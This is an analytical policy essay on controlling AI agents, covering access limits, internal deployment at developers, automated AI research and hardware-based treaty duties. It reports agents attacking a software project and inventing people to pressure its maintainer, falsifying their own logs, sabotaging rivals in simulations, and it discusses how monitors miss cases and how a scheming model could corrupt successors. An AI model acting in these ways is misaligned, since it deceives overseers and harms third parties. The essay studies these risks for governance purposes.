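An action's autonomy and its risk can differ widely. Anthropic had Claude rate actions for both on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are a model's rough estimates, but the contrast is plausible, since an agent that works alone all night on a harmless task poses little danger.

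### Varying access while the model stays fixed

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, isolated the effect of access by holding the model's decision constant. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each, the agent read content containing a malicious instruction, for example to delete the file it was meant to summarise. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it unchanged under several authorisations. One set no limit on actions or resources, and three others allowed only what the task needed.

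Under the broad authorisation, the harmful request went through in 8.9 to 37.8 per cent of valid decisions, depending on the model. Under the narrow authorisations, no harmful request went through, and the system never refused a request that the task permitted. The models had still chosen the wrong action 2,054 times, so the limits changed only whether those choices took effect.

This is good evidence that narrow permissions contain ordinary failures, but Hagverdiyev assumed that the service enforcing the limits worked as intended and that nobody could forge its credentials. The experiment therefore does not show whether the limits would hold against a model able to attack the enforcement itself. Researchers also wrote the list of permitted actions for each scenario in advance, which is difficult in a working company. Kanchi (2026) points out in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that companies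 grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change hourly. An agent may be technically able to cancel any job in a project when its assignment covers only one.

Kanchi studied this gap directly. If *P* is the set of actions the system permits and *D* the smaller set that the agent's assignment covers, a violation is any action in *P* but outside *D* that changes something. In one simulation, two agents running the same model each had to finish a software release on shared machines. In the competitive version, an agent's reward was

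*R* = 50 + (own score − rival's score) / 2

so wrecking a rival that would have scored 100 was worth 50 points. Permissions never changed. Kanchi varied the reward, whether the agent's list of options included acting on the rival's work, and whether the list stated the payoff. When the option was not on the list, none of the three models tested ever took it, although the tool for doing so was still available. With competition, the listed option and the stated payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 52 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Faced with an identical temptation, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes, while older ones did so in about nine out of ten.

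In a second simulation, where the agents handled security incidents, enforcing the assignment blocked every violation. But narrow permissions cannot prevent harm done through authorised actions. An agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which its assignment allowed.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The July tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI targeted real people come closest to a real-world comparison of models with equal access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, but in ten runs they used the access they had for purposes nobody had intended.

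| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

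Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions explain how the harm was possible, but not why the five other models did nothing similar in 44 runs. Some of them may have lacked the skill, and Mythos 5 may also be more inclined to such behaviour. The figures aren't enough to separate these two explanations. Comparisons between the models are also less precise than the figures suggest, because the runs were not independent once agents began to reuse one another's material, and because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

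AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during tests. A rule that lists safe permissions can therefore go out of date, much as a compute threshold does.

### The argument for control at the point of use

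The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, giving the organisations that adopt it time to learn how to control it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and think society should concentrate on limiting power through familiar engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege. They put less trust in making the model itself safe, because whether an action is harmful often depends on context the model lacks.

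Several large and mid-sized American banks tightened the limits on their own AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). Its unnamed sources said the banks limit how long an agent can keep working, keep passwords and records out of its reach, and separate it from critical systems. The banks also isolate test environments from daily operations, prepare backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down, and are bringing agents into their existing programmes for managing staff identities and access. No evidence is available yet on how well the limits work, but they show that deployers can impose restrictions within months, without waiting for a treaty or for the model's developer.

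### The argument that access limits fail against a capable system

Stix and colleagues doubt that their own framework will hold in the long term. Limits on access also make models less useful, so commercial and strategic pressure to loosen them will grow as models improve. A much more capable system might also persuade or compel people to widen its access, or get round the limits in an unforeseen way. The invented identities in AISI's tests were an early, unsuccessful attempt at persuasion. Verma adds that nobody can contain what they cannot see, which applies to any limit an agent can breach without setting off an alarm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls the model's alignment the company's "primary lever", although OpenAI is also deploying monitoring widely.

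Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. His 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human" argues that AI systems become hard to control when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chat assistant is general and fairly intelligent but does little by itself. Aguirre would regulate systems more strictly the more of the three properties they have, and would prohibit the most powerful systems by capping compute. Under his scheme, access limits are useful because a system stripped of autonomy no longer has the dangerous combination. But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add to a finished model, because anyone who can run the model can connect it to tools.

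The two positions disagree mainly about whether a system could become better at finding gaps in its restrictions than people are at closing them. The incidents of 2026 fit both views. Most of the barriers that failed had ordinary defects that better engineering would have fixed, such as a test environment with an unintended internet connection or an alert that staff did not act on. But large organisations always have such defects, and the more capable agents found more of them. How much this matters depends on the degree of loss of control. A limit that holds 99 times in 100 would prevent most deviations, but it would be poor protection against strict loss of control, where a single failure is enough.

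### Access as the object of an agreement

Access is a good guide to the risk from any one model, since a failure can do more when access is wider, but it is a poor guide to how the risk differs between models. An agreement that graded agents by access alone would have treated all seven models in AISI's tests alike. Autonomy without access is an even worse guide to the risk, as the routine system checks in Anthropic's data illustrate.

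Limits on an agent's access cap the harm it can do while they hold. Carefully configured limits probably hold against most systems now in use, but nobody can guarantee that they would hold against a system capable of strict loss of control.

Access does best on the third test. A limit on access applies when an agent acts, so it can cover models that their developers never release and models trained before the agreement existed. But the duty has to cover the access an agent actually has. In several of the 2026 incidents, staff had already intended the access to be narrow, so a rule that only required narrow intended access would have changed nothing.

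Checking compliance is the hardest part of limiting agents' autonomy and access. A chip stays where its owner installed it, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes permissions that a user can change with one keystroke. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one agent's session, so even the developer sees little of what happens in its customers' products, and a foreign inspector would see less. Governments could still require the companies that build and deploy agents to limit the agents' access, and could ask for proof of compliance.

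The first duty would be least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Companies cannot leave this to the model. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of how agents choose among their tools, found that models from different families tend to use more powerful tools than a task needs, for example when a request covered several items that a narrower tool could have handled one by one. An authority would also need to define excess, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) suggests counting any use of a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one could do the job. It gave each of eleven models six tools that could all do the job, three of which had higher privileges than the rest and were therefore unnecessary.

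The second duty would be to keep logs, which are the main evidence an inspector could examine afterwards. The logs would have to be stored where the agent cannot access them, because in July some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. Kanchi's simulations used a log in which each entry depends cryptographically on the one before, so later tampering can be detected.

The third duty, human approval, works badly if it applies to every action. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers caught it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught about 5 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects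 and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also defending its decision to make the automated check the default. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with reviewer fatigue.

When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39 per cent of them. People apparently look harder at a few important decisions than at many small ones, which favours a short treaty list of actions that need consent, such as starting new agents or using credentials on an outside system. Such a list is compatible with Anthropic's position in February 2026, when it argued against laws that require approval of every action and said the aim should be that people can monitor an agent and intervene.

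Default settings may be the easiest part of an agent's autonomy and access to inspect. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its subscription plans. An authority with an ordinary subscription could check such a default, but not the settings of a developer's own test environment, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

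## Is the risk concentrated in use inside the developers?

AI agents often have their widest access inside the company that built the underlying model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The definition covers systems that already work and perform useful tasks, not those that staff are still building. Apollo Research has argued since 2025 that these internal systems carry the highest risk of loss of control. If that is right, an agreement that regulated only products on the market would miss the riskiest systems.

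### How internal systems differ from released ones

Customers reach a frontier model through an interface that the developer meters and logs. The developer trains that version to refuse harmful requests and adds filters. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They can also rewrite a system's standing instructions and connect it to other AI systems, so that one model calls on several others with little human involvement. An internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs. Kwon and Casper describe features that internal systems can have, because outsiders cannot find out which features each system has.

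The ability to start training runs matters most for loss of control, because an agent with access to training can change the developer's next model. A customer's agent can't do that, though it can damage the customer's business or break into somebody else's.

Outsiders also hear less about internal systems. Users, researchers and journalists report problems with released products, but problems with internal systems become public only if the company chooses to disclose them. Staff can also keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to new tools without issuing a new version, so an assessment may soon be out of date.

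Internal systems are usually newer too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first exist inside the companies developing them, and that companies might increasingly withhold systems from customers to protect a competitive lead. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI was running a test that included a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra more than six weeks later.

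### Models that stay off the market

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release, but it still had the weights and could run the model for its own work. OpenAI's pause later that month probably covered GPT-6.1 Astra, since it applied to the company's most capable models, but California says the pause lasted only five days. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff have used the model since.

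Anthropic is a better-documented case. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research there, and found that the speed-up came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

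An authority that tested models only at release would have been slow to notice that progress had sped up. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores are compatible with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of the internal models rule that out.

Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is sceptical of the company's plans. Anthropic's researchers can still use new models. If a model advances the frontier, though, they must wait 14 days before using it for research on future models. A pause in releases can therefore increase the share of AI use that only the developer can see.

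### Apollo's argument about handoff

In 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues worried about scheming systems, which covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In their main scenario, a company unknowingly uses such a system to automate its own AI research. By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues could describe how far that automation had gone. They call the process handoff and divide it into three parts.

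1. Agents do the work. They write research code, prepare training data and supply the reward signal, which is the score that tells a model in training whether it did well.
2. Agents review the work. They monitor other agents for harmful behaviour and check the quality of what those agents produce.
3. Agents make the decisions. They choose which questions to investigate, and eventually approve steps such as a large training run, an internal deployment or a release.

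Companies have a reason to go through all three. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest remaining step limits the speed of a whole process. If agents did a share *p* of the work instantly, the process could run at most 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast. The limit is 10 times with 90 per cent of the work automated and 20 times with 95 per cent. The more a company has automated, the more speed it loses by keeping a person in any remaining step. Human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for people, so removing the waits could make them up to five times as fast.

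The danger comes from handing over this work without knowing what the agents are inclined to do. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company could therefore give a misaligned agent an employee's access. The agent might interfere with the next model's training to give it the same unintended goal, or sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The next model would be more capable and could do the same more effectively. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle.

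Human oversight would weaken at the same time. People would mostly see what AI reviewers passed on to them, and would receive more than they could check. Once agents also chose the research questions, staff might no longer understand which goals the research served. Formal approval may not help much. In a trial at Anthropic, 86 per cent of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

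The least certain step is from a misbehaving agent to a corrupted successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a good score on the test in front of them. To corrupt a successor on purpose, an agent would have to keep to one aim over many sessions and get its changes past staff and other agents. No publicly recorded incident from 2026 shows an agent doing this. But a fault could pass to the next model without any plan, for example if agents that tolerate cheating also grade the next model's training tasks. METR also judged, in a May risk report quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning unauthorised copies running inside the company.

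The argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June that the company had not reached that point, and Amodei repeated in November that current AI cannot do it. A corrupted test or training run could do harm well before then, although faster research would leave less time to find the corruption.

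### The companies' figures

Pistillo and colleagues collected figures on each part of handoff from the companies' own publications. Handoff has gone furthest for work. By November 2026 Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These figures measure output, and their relationship to research progress is uncertain. For example, an agent may write 90 per cent of the code for a program that a person designed in detail.

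Anthropic's figure for who leads the work is more informative. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic says no measured part of the work is fully autonomous, so the figure does not mean that Claude decides a quarter of the research. Claude models also rated the work, so the estimate is less independent than it looks. The average could also understate the risk, because agents might lead every task in one line of research.

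People review very little of this activity. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50. That is one in 2,000 of those flagged and, by Apollo's calculation, at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

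Human review of a small share of sessions could be adequate, since most sessions are routine and the filters should pass on the worst. But neither company has published the important number, which is how many serious cases never reach a person. Apollo has tested the automated monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but no comparable test of the human reviewers is public. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps.

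People can also be slow to act on what they see. When an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another 2.5 hours after the review began. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that staff are supposed to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Anthropic says its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript.

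Pistillo and colleagues also warn that an incident could cause a surge in flags. If it produced 5,000 flags and people could read 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take about two years. The example is too simple, since Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times as many flags in an ordinary week and AI systems remove nearly all of them before a person reads any. The two-year estimate would apply only to flags left after filtering, and a company in an emergency would presumably assign more people to read them. But the company would then be relying on AI filters to remove most flags just when staff had reason to doubt its AI systems.

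### How control can erode without a misaligned model

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. In the paper, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm.

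They used one of their methods to look for orders that fail in this way, and found that a command to shut down an agent could come too late because the warning arrived late or because staff had to follow a slow procedure after receiving it. The study dates from June 2026, when OpenAI's staff received an alert about the ExploitGym test and let the test continue. The September training run also continued long after a person had begun to review it.

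The method for studying everyday work found four ways in which safeguards could weaken although nobody breaks a rule and no component fails:

- **Drift.** One set of policies governs permissions, code review and monitoring. Over months, staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never caught anything, while the number of changes to review grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the safeguards that should back one another up weaken together.
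- **A new model.** When the company upgrades its agent, the agent's abilities change overnight, while the monitors are still tuned to its predecessor.
- **Saturation.** Agents write code, tests and documentation, and later agents and reviewers treat these as the standard for what is normal. Any bias in the agents' work then becomes part of the check on it.
- **Anchored review.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

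AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, which is much like the second case. None of the four requires an agent with a bad goal, so better alignment alone would not remove them.

Carlucci and colleagues also examined how developers' published safety documents assign authority. The documents name someone who can widen the use of a model, but nobody who can narrow it. They also leave unclear who may pause a system and who reports incidents. Developers may have assigned these duties privately.

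The study shows how control could fail but not how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they note that other analysts might have listed different hazards. The method behind the four patterns also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it offers little insight into agents that deliberately evade their monitors, which are the subject of Apollo's argument.

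### Where the incidents of 2026 began

Pistillo and colleagues claim that this year's incidents all originated in internal deployment, but whether they did depends on how internal deployment is defined. Apollo's 2025 definition covers any system available only to its developer, which could include a model being tested. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only systems already in operation and producing value. The table uses this narrower definition, and its last column is an inference from the published accounts.

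| Case | What the model was doing | Internal deployment in the narrower sense? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spreadsheet task, May | Training | No |
| Hugging Face, July | Taking a test at OpenAI | Doubtful |
| Three organisations, from April | Taking tests run by Anthropic and Irregular | Doubtful |
| AISI's cyber ranges, July | Taking tests at a government institute | No |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Training | No |
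| Email scripts, reported November | Training | No |
| Claude on outside websites, reported October | Tests and ordinary internal work | Partly |
| OpenAI's monitoring, reported October | Carrying out tasks, setting unclear | Possibly |
| Google and Meta | Unclear | Unknown |

Apollo's list of incidents includes the training run of 20 September, so Pistillo and colleagues must be using "internal deployment" for almost anything a model does before it leaves the developer. In that broad sense, the claim is largely right. In the narrower sense, only one case in the table clearly involved internal deployment, and only in part.

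A treaty would have to specify when its duties begin. If they began when a company put a working model into internal use, a developer could argue that a model in training or under test was not yet covered. The agents that first tried to break out of OpenAI's environment in May were in training. OpenAI also treats the stages as separate. According to TechRadar, the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears "during training, evaluation, and deployment". A duty that applied whenever a developer ran a model with tools, from the first training run onwards, would avoid the argument over definitions.

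Apollo's list omits AISI's tests. AISI builds no frontier models, so its tests weaken the claim that the risk is peculiar to developers. In OpenAI's account of third-party cyber evaluations, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public view. Neither developer was running the test, so neither company's monitoring of its internal agents would have covered it. As in the attack on Hugging Face, a capable model was running without commercial filters, and its operator had misjudged what it would do with its access. These conditions are most common inside developers, but other organisations can create them.

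### Reasons to look beyond the developers

Developers have better records of their internal agents than of almost any other use of AI. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI's monitor caught the September run within minutes. No developer can search transcripts or monitor runs this way for a model whose weights are public. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and OpenAI said in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have the abilities its own agents had used to break into computer systems. Customers also run many agents, with oversight that the developer can't see.

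Good records do not guarantee good oversight. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January break-in. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that both companies limit their claims about monitoring. OpenAI, for example, claims to cover only "most" settings.

People still set the direction of research. Pistillo and colleagues accept that decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff, and that senior staff still approve the most consequential steps. METR likewise found that human researchers were in control at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In one Anthropic project, the only meaningful human contribution was already just choosing the direction.

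In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet pushed its research past a threshold in its safety policy. That was a reasonable objection in the summer, but it no longer holds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

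*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic has therefore not said that its current models have doubled the pace of research.

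METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between this figure and METR's estimate suggests that self-reported productivity is a poor measure of research progress, or that other steps still hold the research back.

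Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is fair and would also apply to reports made under a treaty.

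Anthropic's own assessments have also offered unreliable reassurance. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. In the autumn, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a commercial reason to present its research as fast and its risks as manageable.

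How concentrated the risk is depends on the degree of loss of control. Deviations happen wherever people give agents access, including in customers' businesses. Strict loss of control through a corrupted successor can happen only where agents help build frontier models, which for now means a few companies. Open-weight models spread the risk of deviations widely, but few of the people who download them could train a frontier successor.

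### What a waiting period would limit

Every frontier developer uses its own models internally, so internal use alone is a poor guide to risk. Pistillo and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the work agents lead and what agents can do without approval, such as how much computing power they can use for experiments. A company whose agents ranked high on both would have the least human control over its research.

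Anthropic's 14-day wait shows what a limit on internal use could achieve. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next and gives people time to study the new one. He wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly one to two months apart, so with a wait that long, the agents Anthropic uses for research would usually be at least one model behind its newest.

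The wait would limit the speed of a misalignment cycle. It would do little about incidents like those of 2026, in which agents were in training or taking tests, not doing research on a successor. Anthropic also exempts safety work from the wait, so a newly trained model could begin that work at once. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues described in 2025 how a scheming system could take over the work of safety researchers, as one of the dangers they identified.

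## How far do obligations on chips and data centres limit the systems most likely to escape?

Nothing published about the 2026 incidents suggests that a model moved off the chips its operator controlled. OpenAI's agents acted on Hugging Face's servers, but the model directing them ran on hardware that OpenAI used. An authority that knew where such hardware was, and could order its operator to switch it off, would have a physical way to stop an agent, which rules about permissions cannot provide.

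### The duties in two proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs and relies on four duties concerning hardware. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

1. Governments locate the chips that already exist. They would use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services.
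2. Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents place it in a declared facility within 120 days. Chips form a single cluster if they stand together, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a shared task over a network. Each government gives the coalition's technical body a register of locations, types and quantities, updates it at least every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. A broken chip stays on the books until the technical body certifies its destruction.
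3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips, and the coalition's governing council may cap yearly production.
4. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and ask the operator for a list of its workloads. They can also run some of those workloads again to see whether the list is accurate. If they can't rule out banned training, the operator has to switch the chips off.

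Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China's emerging domestic industry is a partial exception.

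The threshold of 16 is a compromise. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let large training runs continue and use access to chips as a reward for accepting oversight. National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest runs and, later, audits of the largest data centres. A company that refused could not build up a large stock of advanced chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, would harmonise the national rules and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled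 on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant.

The agreement would start with a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Later chips could include hardware that confirms their location, limits how fast they exchange data, or stops them working unless an outside party keeps renewing a signed certificate.

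Belfield relies mainly on chip supply to put pressure on states. Advanced chips become outdated within a few years, so a state that loses access soon falls behind. But this pressure works on importing countries, and the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at American companies and a British government institute. The United States and Britain would both be on the exporters' side, since Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Of his proposals, only the domestic rules would have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, and those focus on large training runs, large data centres and releases.

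### How many agents a site can run

Chips limit the size of training runs, so a cap on training compute depends on rules about chips. They also limit how much work a finished model can do at once. OpenAI published unusually precise figures for one such case in September 2026, when it announced that an unreleased system had solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

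About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That comes to about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 a second for each agent. Nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof when the company announced it, but the amount of work doesn't depend on whether the proof is right.

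Any estimate of the hardware needed for that speed is rough, because OpenAI has not published the system's size. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If the system used a trillion parameters for every token, the agents needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or roughly 800 H100s each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one had a trillion parameters but used a tenth of them for each token, about 80 chips would be enough.

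Both figures are minimums, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and agents also have to process everything they read. The cost gives a much higher estimate. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică*, citing the BBC, puts the cost at around $10 million at current prices, which would pay for about 38,000 chips at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip. The true number is probably lower, since the price may include a provider's profit.

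All three estimates are above the 16-chip threshold, so a swarm of this size would need hardware that its owner had to declare. But the two lower estimates are well below 10,000 chips, the size at which Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find a site even if its owner hides it. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July tests could have run on as few as about 100 chips, assuming the same speed and a trillion parameters per token.

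A swarm can also be spread across many sites. The 10,000 Navier-Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, fewer than nine a second in total, which an ordinary internet connection could carry. Many small sites could each run a copy of the model and cooperate without exceeding 25 gigabits a second. The draft would still count them as one cluster because they would be working on a shared task, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

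Hardware limits restrict how much work AI agents can do more reliably than they reveal where that work is happening. Scale matters most for AI-run research, which already occupies thousands of agents at Anthropic. Agents that improve models also need chips for experiments, so a shortage would slow both the agents and their experiments. A cap on chip production could create such a shortage, but only gradually, as existing chips wore out or became outdated.

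The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't cap the amount of permitted inference. If the model used a trillion parameters per token, the Navier-Stokes run would have taken about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is more than twice what the draft would allow for further training of an existing model, but the operations would not count toward its limits because none of them changed the model.

### Sixteen chips can run a model they could not train

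A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so the model would need 13 chips. A cluster of 16 would have 280 GB left over as working memory for the agents. The draft covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so the owner of this one would not have to declare it.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 with training in mind. They assume each chip runs at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The table applies that speed to several tasks.

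| Task for 16 H100s | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval | About 7 days |
| Train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's cap | About 2 years |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold | About 200 years |
| Write the 130 billion tokens of the Navier-Stokes run, with a trillion parameters per token | At least 6 months |
| Start running a finished trillion-parameter model | As long as it takes to load the file |

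The same small cluster would need two centuries to train a frontier model but could start running one within hours of receiving it. Halving the threshold to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues say may become necessary, would help only a little, because engineers often store each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality. The trillion-parameter model would then fit on seven chips.

Supporters of chip rules can answer that a few chips support only a few slow copies. At best, 16 H100s could generate about 8,000 tokens a second with this model, enough for nearly 200 agents at the speed of the Navier-Stokes run. Delays in reading memory would reduce that number, perhaps to a few dozen. This would severely limit a research effort and slow any attempt to overwhelm human defenders with large numbers of agents.

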